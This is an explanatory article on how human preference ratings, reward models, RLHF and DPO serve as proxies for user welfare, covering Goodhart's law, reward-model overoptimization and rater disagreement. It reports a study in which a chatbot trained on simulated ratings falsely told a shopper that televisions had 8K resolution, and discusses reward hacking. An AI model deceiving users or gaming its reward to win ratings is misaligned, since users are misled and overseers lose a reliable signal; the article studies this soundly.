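# Human preference ratings as proxies for user welfare when training language models

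## What raters judge and what benefits a user

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on human preference ratings. People called raters read the model's answers and either choose the better of two or score a single answer. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these ratings to build a second model, the reward model, which predicts the score a rater would give. They then adjust the language model, or policy, until its answers score highly. Developers are usually said to want the answers to benefit the people who use them, but they cannot measure that benefit, so they use the ratings as a proxy for it.

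Users can give high ratings to replies that don't benefit them. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture, and asks a store's chatbot which of three sets to buy. The chatbot, which has product data that the shopper lacks, says that two of the sets have 8K resolution, when in fact none of them does. The shopper likes the clear answer, rates the chat highly, buys one of the two and discovers at home that it doesn't have 8K. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this false claim from a small language model trained on simulated ratings of the kind that customers give at the end of a chat. An honest reply that none of the three sets would do would have served the shopper better, even if it might have pleased them less.

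### Four quantities

This example involves four quantities. The first is the shopper's welfare, meaning how well things go for the shopper as a result of the answer, including the money spent, any trip back to the store, and the years spent watching the chosen screen. The second is how a fully informed person, who had read the product data and knew what the shopper needed, would judge the answer. The third is the rating the shopper actually gave. The fourth is the reward model's prediction of that rating, the only one of the four that RLHF directly trains the language model to increase.

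Call them *W*, *J*, *R* and *P*, and suppose for the moment that a single scale fits them all. The total error of the proxy then splits into three parts:

*W* − *P* = (*W* − *J*) + (*J* − *R*) + (*R* − *P*)

Separating the three differences is algebraically trivial but useful, because they have different causes and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

*W* − *J* is a value gap, because a person can have all the facts and still misjudge what is good for them. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a smoker who enjoys cigarettes but despises the habit and worries about the consequences. More information would not change that smoker's next choice.

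*J* − *R* is an information gap, as in the shopper's case. Liang and colleagues treat a rating at the end of a conversation as a forecast of how things will turn out, based on beliefs that the conversation has just shaped. A model can therefore get a higher rating by improving either the outcome or the rater's opinion of the outcome, and the rating looks the same in both cases. Haste and inattention also widen this gap.

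*R* − *P* is a prediction gap. Lambert and Calandra (2023) reported in *The Alignment Ceiling* that reward models of the time often agreed with at most 60 to 75 percent of the human choices that developers had held back for testing, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Some of the shortfall is presumably due to raters disagreeing with one another. But a perfect reward model would not have helped the shopper, because the shopper gave the false answer a high rating.

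The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses "proxy gap" for the whole difference between the true objective and the reward used in training. It defines the true objective as what developers want, which may differ from what benefits the user. Anderson and colleagues argue that chatbot companies' usage-based prices and retention targets reward more conversation even when the user would be better off with less.

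### Why developers use ratings at all

Ratings can go wrong in many places, but there is a fairly good case for using them because a program can check only some of what makes an answer good. It can compare a number with the solution to a maths problem, run tests on a piece of code, or confirm that a description of the ocean contains no capital letters when the user asked for none, but it cannot tell whether the description is any good. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, a question with no answer key. Most requests to a chatbot are at least partly like this, since no automatic test can tell whether an explanation is clear or a letter is tactful.

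Judging is also easier than writing. Someone who can't write a good poem can often pick the better of two, so developers can collect useful ratings from people who couldn't write good answers themselves. Ratings are also available immediately, while outcomes that matter more, such as regret or progress towards a goal, may take weeks to appear, and developers have to follow up with users to learn about them. Training needs frequent feedback, so developers use ratings.

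Anderson and colleagues, critics of the practice, grant that it works well where a rater can judge success immediately, such as whether an answer followed instructions or explained something clearly. The shopper with the television question could see that the reply was clear, polite and on the subject, but not whether it was true, so the question only looks as if it belongs in this group.

### Annotators and users

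Training can use ratings from annotators or users. Companies hire annotators to judge answers under written instructions. Users come to the product with their own needs, and may press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or choose between two answers shown side by side. Ratings from users are called user feedback. Annotators and users know different things and have different reasons to care about the answers.

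Annotation is an industry in which, according to Lambert, a typical contract is worth about $500,000 and much of the early work is thrown away while the buyer and supplier settle what they want. The instructions for annotators can run to many pages. In 2022, OpenAI released the ones it used for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, which cover how to rank answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. An annotator following such instructions may look up a television's specifications if the pay and the time per item allow it, but doesn't know how big the shopper's living room is and loses nothing if the television is wrong.

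The user, unlike the annotator, knows the living room and will bear the consequences of a bad answer. But the user doesn't know the answer to the question they asked, and nobody pays them to check it. Most who rate the chat will do so long before the product arrives. Annotators are therefore better placed to judge facts that a diligent stranger could look up, while users are better placed to judge whether an answer suits their circumstances. Lambert lists it as an open question whether labels that people produce as paid work carry over to end users, and whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. Lambert and Calandra add that developers fit the reward model to a closed set of comparisons that does not represent the people who will use the product.

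### What counts as welfare

How well any rating tracks welfare depends on what welfare is. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. Derek Parfit set out this scheme in 1984, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls it standard but argues against it.

Hedonism identifies welfare with the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, a rating given seconds after reading may honestly report something that matters, how pleasant the answer was to read, but it covers only those few seconds. Jeremy Bentham, the classic hedonist, measured pleasures by their intensity and duration, and the evenings with the television last far longer than the chat. The standard objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give a person any experiences they liked, though none of it would be real. Many people say they would refuse to plug in. The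 shopper on the way home from the store is in a mild version of the machine, happy in the false belief that the television is 8K. If their eyesight is too poor for them ever to notice, a hedonist has trouble saying that the lie harmed them beyond the money they paid.

Desire theories, which hold that a life goes well when the person's desires come true, avoid this problem because the shopper wanted the television and not the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry considers which desires should count. Present desires are a poor guide, since a teenager whose mother forbids a nightclub may, for a furious minute, want to shoot himself to punish her. Desires about one's life as a whole are better, but a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood may want to stay only because he cannot picture anything else. The theory could instead count the desires a person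 would have with full information, but even then, John Rawls imagined a brilliant, well-informed mathematician who wants above all to count blades of grass. A quick rating is closest to the present-desire version, the weakest of the three. The practical consequence, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), is that an assistant with access only to the preferences people reveal in their behavior may satisfy their short-term goals at the expense of their long-term well-being.

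Objective list theories hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. On this view, the chatbot did some harm as soon as the shopper believed it, before the shopper paid anything, and no satisfaction score could have measured that harm. Critics call such lists elitist and ask who gets to write them. Defenders can reply that autonomy may be on the list, and that a theory of what is good for people does not justify forcing it on them.

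The answer was bad on all three accounts for the ordinary shopper, who notices the blurred picture and minds, so a developer whose chatbot sells televisions doesn't need to choose among them. The accounts differ on whether a chatbot benefits a student who asks for a finished essay, gets one, is delighted and learns nothing. The student's high rating is good evidence of pleasure and of a satisfied wish, but no evidence of knowledge.

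Even after developers choose an account of welfare, they cannot measure welfare directly. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* stresses construct validity, which is how closely a measure matches the unobservable thing it is meant to capture. It cites a study of people near the end of life in which illness accounted for only 20 percent of the variation in reported well-being. Developers who replaced ratings with health or income data would still be relying on a proxy.

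### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should not aim at preferences, even well-informed ones. Economists and machine-learning researchers use "preference" to mean an ordering of two options, which leaves out the reasons for it. People construct their preferences from values and circumstances, so a ranking someone gave in one setting is a poor guide to what they would endorse in another.

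Full information solves part of this problem, since some preferences change because people learn. Others change because people drift or adapt to an addictive environment, and then neither the old nor the new preference is better informed. A system that optimizes for whatever a person currently wants also risks changing those wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) develops this concern. If interaction with an AI system helps form a person's preferences, the person could be highly satisfied whether the system respected their agency or shaped what they came to want.

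Tan and colleagues also argue that annotators comparing two answers are judging how well each meets some standard, such as following the instructions or avoiding harm, and are seldom reporting which answer they would like to receive. Tan and colleagues call this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgement. On this view, ratings are evidence about a standard, and the proper target of training is the standard itself. For a general chatbot, they propose the ideal of a good assistant, which does not presume to know what the person values, does not pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer, and may refuse to help with harming others. They leave the details for society to settle.

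This is a persuasive description of annotation. It fits the instructions that companies write, and it explains how someone with no interest in televisions can rate advice about them. But the proposal helps the shopper less, because it addresses the value gap and not the information gap. Tan and colleagues themselves accept a single numerical reward in narrow settings where people readily trade price against quality, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, and shopping for a television is surely another. An annotator who asked whether a good assistant would give the chatbot's reply would still have approved it, unless they had looked up the resolution.

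### Goodhart's law

Ratings would do less damage if developers used them only to grade finished models, because training on ratings changes how they relate to user welfare. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. First, selecting for a high score on any inexact measure also selects for error in the score. Second, extreme scores may occur under conditions where the old relationship never held. Third, intervening to raise the score can break the causal link that made it informative. Fourth, other parties may game the score for their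 own ends.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Before training, it produces each of the first two 49 percent of the time and the worst 2 percent of the time. The reward is 60 percent true quality and 40 percent an irrelevant feature, and the worst answer has enough of that feature to get the highest reward. A developer who sampled the untrained model would see little wrong, because the best answer gets a higher reward than the second-best and the worst rarely appears. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by exp(*r*/λ), where *r* is the answer's reward and a smaller λ means harder optimization, and rescales the results to sum to one. As optimization gets harder, average quality first rises from about 0.74, because the best answer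 becomes more likely relative to the second-best, and then falls towards 0.4 as the model comes to produce the worst answer almost every time.

Overoptimization occurs when a proxy's score keeps rising while the true goal stalls or declines. How bad it gets depends on the size of the proxy's rare errors. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as extreme errors become more common relative to extremes of real quality, strong optimization becomes useless and then harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton looked for this effect in reward models. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they found that optimizing a policy hard enough against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower its score on a stronger reward model.

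## How ratings become a training signal

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is one of the few published accounts that trace ratings from the annotator to the trained model. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT with about 40 contractors. Candidates took a screening test that scored them partly on how closely they agreed with the researchers about which answers were better and which passages were sensitive. The researchers then trained the contractors they hired, answered their questions in a shared chat room and revised confusing instructions.

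OpenAI's instructions defined helpfulness to include answering the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", and truthfulness to include correcting a false premise. For borderline cases, OpenAI told annotators to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help. Tan and colleagues say that annotators seldom report which answer they themselves would like, but this question asks for roughly that, combined with a standard for good assistants.

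Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can conflict. OpenAI had annotators put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned from ratings based on somewhat different priorities from those used to evaluate the result. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting truthfulness and harmlessness first during training would have forced difficult design decisions, such as when the model should refuse a request, which they left for later.

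OpenAI also tried asking annotators whether an answer was potentially harmful, which was probably the closest any of its questions came to measuring user welfare. It dropped the question because annotators had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. It replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or gave harmful advice.

An annotator gave each answer a quality score from 1 to 7 and filled in the yes-or-no boxes, then ranked the four to nine answers to that prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, because four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. OpenAI encouraged ties where two answers seemed equally good, but dropped them from training.

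Most developers also train on which answer won. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early Anthropic screen where annotators rated how much better one answer was than the other on an eight-point scale, but training used only which answer won. Lambert points out that the winner need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. If both replies to the shopper had invented an 8K television, training would still have favored the one that the annotator thought read better.

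### Scores on separate criteria

A choice between two answers does not record the rater's reasons, but NVIDIA has released a series of datasets that record some of them. In *HelpSteer* (2023), annotators scored each answer separately on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The last three concern how the answer communicates. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues kept these five criteria, each scored from 0 to 4, and hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States.

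Under these guidelines, an accurate answer should lose points for correctness if it leaves out something necessary, and annotators can tick a box when "key information is missing". They can also mark themselves unsure if they cannot verify an important claim, such as the television's resolution. But the reward model that Wang and colleagues trained predicts only the five scores, not whether the annotator was unsure.

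At least three people scored each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people scored it, and the developers kept the three sets of scores that agreed best. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 over the project, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The vendor and the researchers discarded about half of all annotations to reach that level. Much of the discarded work was presumably careless, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people can also disagree because their preferences differ.

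Developers who want to train on several scores have to decide what each is worth. For some of their training runs, Wang and colleagues used this total:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

Suppose an annotator scores two replies to the shopper: the false one that recommends two "8K" sets, and the honest one that says none of the three sets will do. The scores below are invented.

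| Reply | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, annotator did not check | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6.95 |
| False, annotator checked | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4.55 |
| Honest | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6.30 |

If the developer ranks replies by helpfulness alone, the false reply ranks higher whether or not the annotator checked. If the developer uses the weighted total, the honest reply ranks higher only if the annotator caught the error. Wang and colleagues used helpfulness alone for pairs that people had scored and the weighted total for pairs that the reward model had scored. The two rules will usually favor the same reply, because helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in their data. Wang and colleagues chose the weights that best separated good answers from worse ones on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rather than by measuring what users needed.

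Training then builds one set of weights into the model for everyone. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* proves that this helps when the objective is stable and matches the reward. When different uses call for different weights, the model performs better under the weights chosen in training but is less flexible under others.

The wording of instructions can have a similar effect. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 comparisons and asked the programmers among their annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code was correct. A reward model trained only on the coding comparisons picked the right program 55 percent of the time on the coding part of JudgeBench, where only correctness counts and guessing would score 50 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect the attention to style was responsible.

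### The reward model

To turn choices into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a number *r* and makes the chance of a rater preferring A to B depend only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula gives the first answer a 69 percent chance of winning. Equal scores give 50 percent, and a difference of 4 gives 98 percent.

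The reward model is itself a language model with a changed ending. Ouyang and colleagues took a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

In the example, the loss is about 0.37 if the rater chose the first answer and 1.17 if the rater chose the second. Choosing the second answer adjusts the two scores more than twice as much, because the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model had given to the answer the rater did not choose (0.69 against 0.31). Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where the predicted percentages fit the observed choices as closely as the model allows.

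OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT correctly predicted about 72 percent of the choices made by annotators whose ratings they were trained on, and about 70 percent of those made by other annotators. Two annotators agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time, so much of the models' error seems to come from disagreement among annotators rather than a failure to learn from their ratings.

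The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a developer could add 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt without changing any prediction. A score of 4 on one question doesn't mean a better answer than a score of 2 on another, and no score marks the point below which an answer does more harm than good. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by annotators averaged zero, but that zero point is a convention. The *HelpSteer2* reward model avoids part of the problem by directly predicting the 0-to-4 scores, which come with written descriptions of what a 0 or a 4 means.

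### Training the policy

To make InstructGPT, OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate about 13,000 examples, most of them answers written by annotators. It then trained the resulting model, called the policy, with reinforcement learning. The policy answered a customer's prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI repeated this 256,000 times with about 31,000 prompts, and no person needed to read any of the answers.

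The reward was not the whole objective. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, with π the policy in training and π₀ the model it started from, the policy tries to maximize the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β ln(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*))

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model. The logarithm in this term, averaged over the policy's answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.02 × ln 10, or about 0.05 points of reward. A modest improvement in score can therefore outweigh the penalty for a large change in behavior.

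The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales, as in the earlier example with three answers, where β was called λ. If the only two answers have scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and were equally likely at the start, the best policy with β at 1 gives the first answer 69 percent of the time, which is also how often raters prefer it. With β at 0.1, it gives the first answer more than 99.9 percent of the time, so the answer that nearly a third of raters preferred hardly ever appears. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that small errors in combining people's ratings can grow at this stage for the same reason. Real training runs may stop well before the policy reaches this optimum.

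The method worked well by the standards of 2022. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. On tasks where answers should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. But they did worse than GPT-3 on some standard reading and translation tests, which OpenAI largely fixed by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back into the training.

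### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives it by running the previous step backwards. If the best policy for a given reward is the starting model reweighted by exp(*r*/β), then anyone who knows the policy can work out the reward it is best for:

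*r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln(π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)) + a term that depends only on *x*

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when they are compared. Substituting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that depends only on the two models' probabilities for the chosen and rejected answers. Developers can then train the policy on the comparisons directly, much as they would train a reward model.

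At the start of training, π and π₀ are identical, so the implied chance that the chosen answer wins is 50 percent. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the implied difference in reward is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, and the implied chance rises to 53 percent. The loss is still high, so training continues to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to that of the rejected one.

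*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls RLHF and DPO two views of the same problem, but they can produce different models in practice. In the *HelpSteer2* experiments, Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model with DPO and with PPO, an RLHF method. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models favor true answers over common misconceptions, rose from 0.60 to 0.63 with DPO and fell to 0.56 with PPO. The comparison is imperfect because the DPO run used helpfulness alone, while the PPO run used the weighted total. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of multiple-choice questions among the training prompts. A developer who looked only at general chat scores would have missed the drop, because PPO did slightly better than DPO on two of the three chat tests.

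### Overoptimization

Reward models are most reliable on answers like those that raters compared, and optimization can move a policy's answers far from those. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. They optimized with both reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

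For reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell along a simple curve:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and *a* and *b* depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data used to train it. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score rises from 0 to a peak of about 1.8 when *d* is 4.5, then falls back to 0 when *d* is 12. Larger policies gained less from optimization but overoptimized by about the same amount.

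Gao and colleagues also found that, for a given amount of drift, adding a drift penalty raised the proxy score but brought no measurable gain in the gold score. This raises doubts about the usual reason for the penalty, that it prevents overoptimization. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives that reason and cites Gao and colleagues for it. A penalty can still keep a policy from drifting too far, but so can ending training early.

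The gold model stands in for raters, so these curves show how *P* diverges from *R*, which is only part of the gap between ratings and welfare.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for DPO and related methods, although they have no separate reward model to exploit. The curve above also fitted these results, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

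Replacing the reward model with a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer, doesn't remove the problem either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a policy on medical questions and rewarded it for satisfying a rubric. On a separate set of hard health questions, the policy's gold score peaked at 31 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. With science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

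It is less clear whether the true score must eventually fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes theoretical work as showing that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods such as best-of-*n*. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) is more cautious, and lists conditions under which the true score only improves, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. It gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount. The proxy still ranks the answers correctly, so picking the one with the highest proxy score does no harm. Errors matter when they change the ranking, especially among the highest-scoring answers.

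The amount of data also matters. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated the gold-model design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It found that performance grows roughly with the square root of ln *M* or *K*, whichever is smaller, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Once *K* exceeds ln *M*, up to a constant, further optimization gains nothing and only more ratings help. Even then, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by only about 22 percent.

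### Pooling people who disagree

Everything so far treats the raters as one slightly inconsistent person. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this person a "mythical user". The mythical user's tastes are those that best explain the pooled comparisons, but this user may not resemble any real person.

Suppose answer A gives 60 percent of users 2 more units of welfare than answer B, and gives the other 40 percent 4 fewer. A is worse on average, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. If users choose between the answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, those who gain from A pick it 88 percent of the time, and those who lose pick it 2 percent of the time. A therefore wins about 54 percent of comparisons (0.6 × 88 + 0.4 × 2). A reward model fitted to these choices scores A 0.14 higher than B, and a policy trained hard enough on that score will give almost everyone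 A.

The majority prevails because choices are a poor measure of how strongly people feel. Someone who would lose 2 units from A rejects it 88 percent of the time, and someone who would lose 4 rejects it only 10 percentage points more often. Gölz and colleagues show that with more than two answers and no limit on drift, RLHF amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that here picks the answer that wins the largest share of its comparisons. Developers who pool ratings are therefore using a voting rule, whether or not they meant to. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that if the voters are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the result does not represent society's preferences. Of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups.

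The example assumes that the average is the right thing to maximize. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends this assumption with a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If individuals and society both obey the standard axioms for choice under risk, society treats people alike, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not provide a way to compare one person's units of utility with another's. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 4 means only that someone chooses very consistently, and people can be consistent about things that matter little to them. Calling B better for users on average therefore requires assuming that people who choose more consistently have more at stake.

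Gölz and colleagues accept that assumption and ask how badly pooling can perform. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a number *s* (β in their paper) sets how sharply choices follow them. The example fits this scale if *s* is 4, the majority values A at 0.5 and B at 0, and the minority values B at 1 and A at 0. Always giving A then yields an average utility of 0.3 when 0.4 was possible, a ratio of 1.33.

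If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about *s*/2. At *s* = 5, where a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99 percent of the time, the exact bound is 2.5, so no method can guarantee users more than about 39 percent of the average utility they could have had. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in head-to-head comparisons, reaches the *s*/2 bound. Even this method would choose A in the example, since A wins most of the comparisons.

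RLHF can do much worse. Its distortion is at least about *s* without a limit on drift. With the limit, distortion can grow exponentially in *s*, and it has no upper bound if the pairs that users compare are drawn in certain correlated ways. DPO has the same problem because it is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers that people compared and the answers that the starting model tends to give. Their paper is *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), and its subtitle includes the phrase "a decent utilitarian aligner", referring to RLHF. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. They studied a version of RLHF that clips rewards to a limited range. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly as *s* × *B*, where *B* limits how far apart, on a logarithmic scale, an answer's probability in the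 comparison data and its probability under the starting model can be. If the two sets of probabilities match, the distortion is proportional to *s*, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor.

This is a good reason to have people rate answers from the model about to be trained, which Lambert recommends on practical grounds. OpenAI mostly did this by comparing answers from its own supervised models. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA instead used answers from 17 models and trained a different one, Meta's Llama 3.3. "Decent" still allows for a substantial loss, because a guarantee proportional to *s* is weak when people choose sharply. Both papers also describe worst cases, so a developer can't tell from them how much the users of an actual chatbot lose.

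Developers remove some disagreement before applying this mathematics. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, as for its predecessor, the team kept the three annotations closest to one another for each comparison. They deleted the comparison if even those were far apart, because they thought the task was too subjective or someone had missed something important. This makes the remaining labels more consistent, but it may well remove comparisons where 60 percent of people mildly prefer one answer and 40 percent strongly prefer the other.

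### Human ratings beside other signals

Human ratings are now one of several sources of reward, and outsiders don't know how large their share is. Lambert's book says that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no openly released model comes with its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's papers are among the more informative from companies that train large models.

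Developers usually use automatic checks where a program can recognize a correct answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that developers use rule-based rewards for mathematics, logical reasoning and competitive programming, but stress that other tasks still need human feedback. Checks can also produce preference pairs without a rater. In Lambert's example, a developer asks a model for a poem about goldfish, once with the condition that every sentence start with the letter g and once without it. The developer then labels the first poem as chosen and the second as rejected.

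AI judges can replace human raters on tasks without an answer key. Two datasets from 2023, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 to rate answers. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4 favors answers that resemble its own. Generative reward models are a newer kind of judge that writes a critique of an answer before scoring it. When Wang and colleagues trained one on their human comparisons, it picked the better answer 84 percent of the time on the RM-Bench test, compared with 82 percent for their best Bradley-Terry model. Averaging 32 critiques raised its accuracy to 86 percent. But even a single judgement took more than 100 times as much computation as one from the Bradley-Terry model. They considered that impractical for reinforcement learning, where the reward model has to score every answer the policy writes, so they used the Bradley-Terry models.

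Rubrics fall somewhere between ratings and automatic checks, since people or models write the criteria and an AI judge usually decides whether an answer meets them. Even if rubrics and automatic checks are convenient to train on, that doesn't show that users are better off with them than with ratings.

NVIDIA still paid more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions to make the comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. It required relevant degrees for scientific questions and work experience for programming, and it let annotators search the internet but not consult a language model. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were also still hiring human specialists in 2025, although they had the strongest AI judges available. NVIDIA did use an AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo, to evaluate the trained model. Llama 3.3's score on MT-Bench, a chat test, rose from 8.3 to 9.2 out of 10 after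 training with one of the new reward models.

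## What raters reward in an answer

Developers pay for human ratings hoping to learn about aspects of quality that no automatic check can measure. This works only if ratings depend more on the answer than on who rated it and when.

### Reliability

Raters agree more about refusals than about factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark model answers for ten kinds of error. Agreement (1 is perfect) was 0.94 on whether an answer refused a reasonable request, but 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, which takes more work to check.

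The crowdworkers also had trouble judging each type of error separately. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as factually wrong more often, although its facts had not changed. They did not mark it down for repetition, refusal or formatting, so a bad overall impression seems to affect ratings for some unrelated errors but not all. This may partly explain why helpfulness and correctness scores correlate so closely in *HelpSteer2*.

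A stricter test is whether people agree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a public 2023 dataset in which about 1,400 people chatted with language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. They found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored nearly the same exchange twice, and in 136 of those pairs (20 percent) the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a model's reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

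Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56 percent of similar pairs, but they appear to have matched pairs by prompt alone. Participants saw up to four models' answers to each prompt, so many of the inconsistencies may reflect differences in the quality of the answers.

Their other dataset is *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harm of the same 150 user requests, rather than models' answers, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing in different words, and 17 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic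 shutdown.

To find out whether inconsistent annotators change the majority label, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. They divided the variance of each annotator's ratings within a theme by the variance of that person's ratings across randomly chosen prompts. A ratio near 1 suggests that the theme made no difference to how the person rated. The researchers then split the annotators at the median ratio, repeatedly drew panels of five, and took each panel's majority verdict, counting ratings above 50 as "harmful".

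Li and colleagues report that filtering out the less consistent annotators flips the majority label for 18.6 percent of prompts, but the details in their appendix suggest a smaller figure. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators disagreed with panels drawn from all annotators on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11 percent. Panels drawn from the less consistent half disagreed with the all-annotator panels on 11 prompts. The 18.6 percent seems to be the sum of the two. Even 11 percent is probably high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts, where a vote or two can decide the label.

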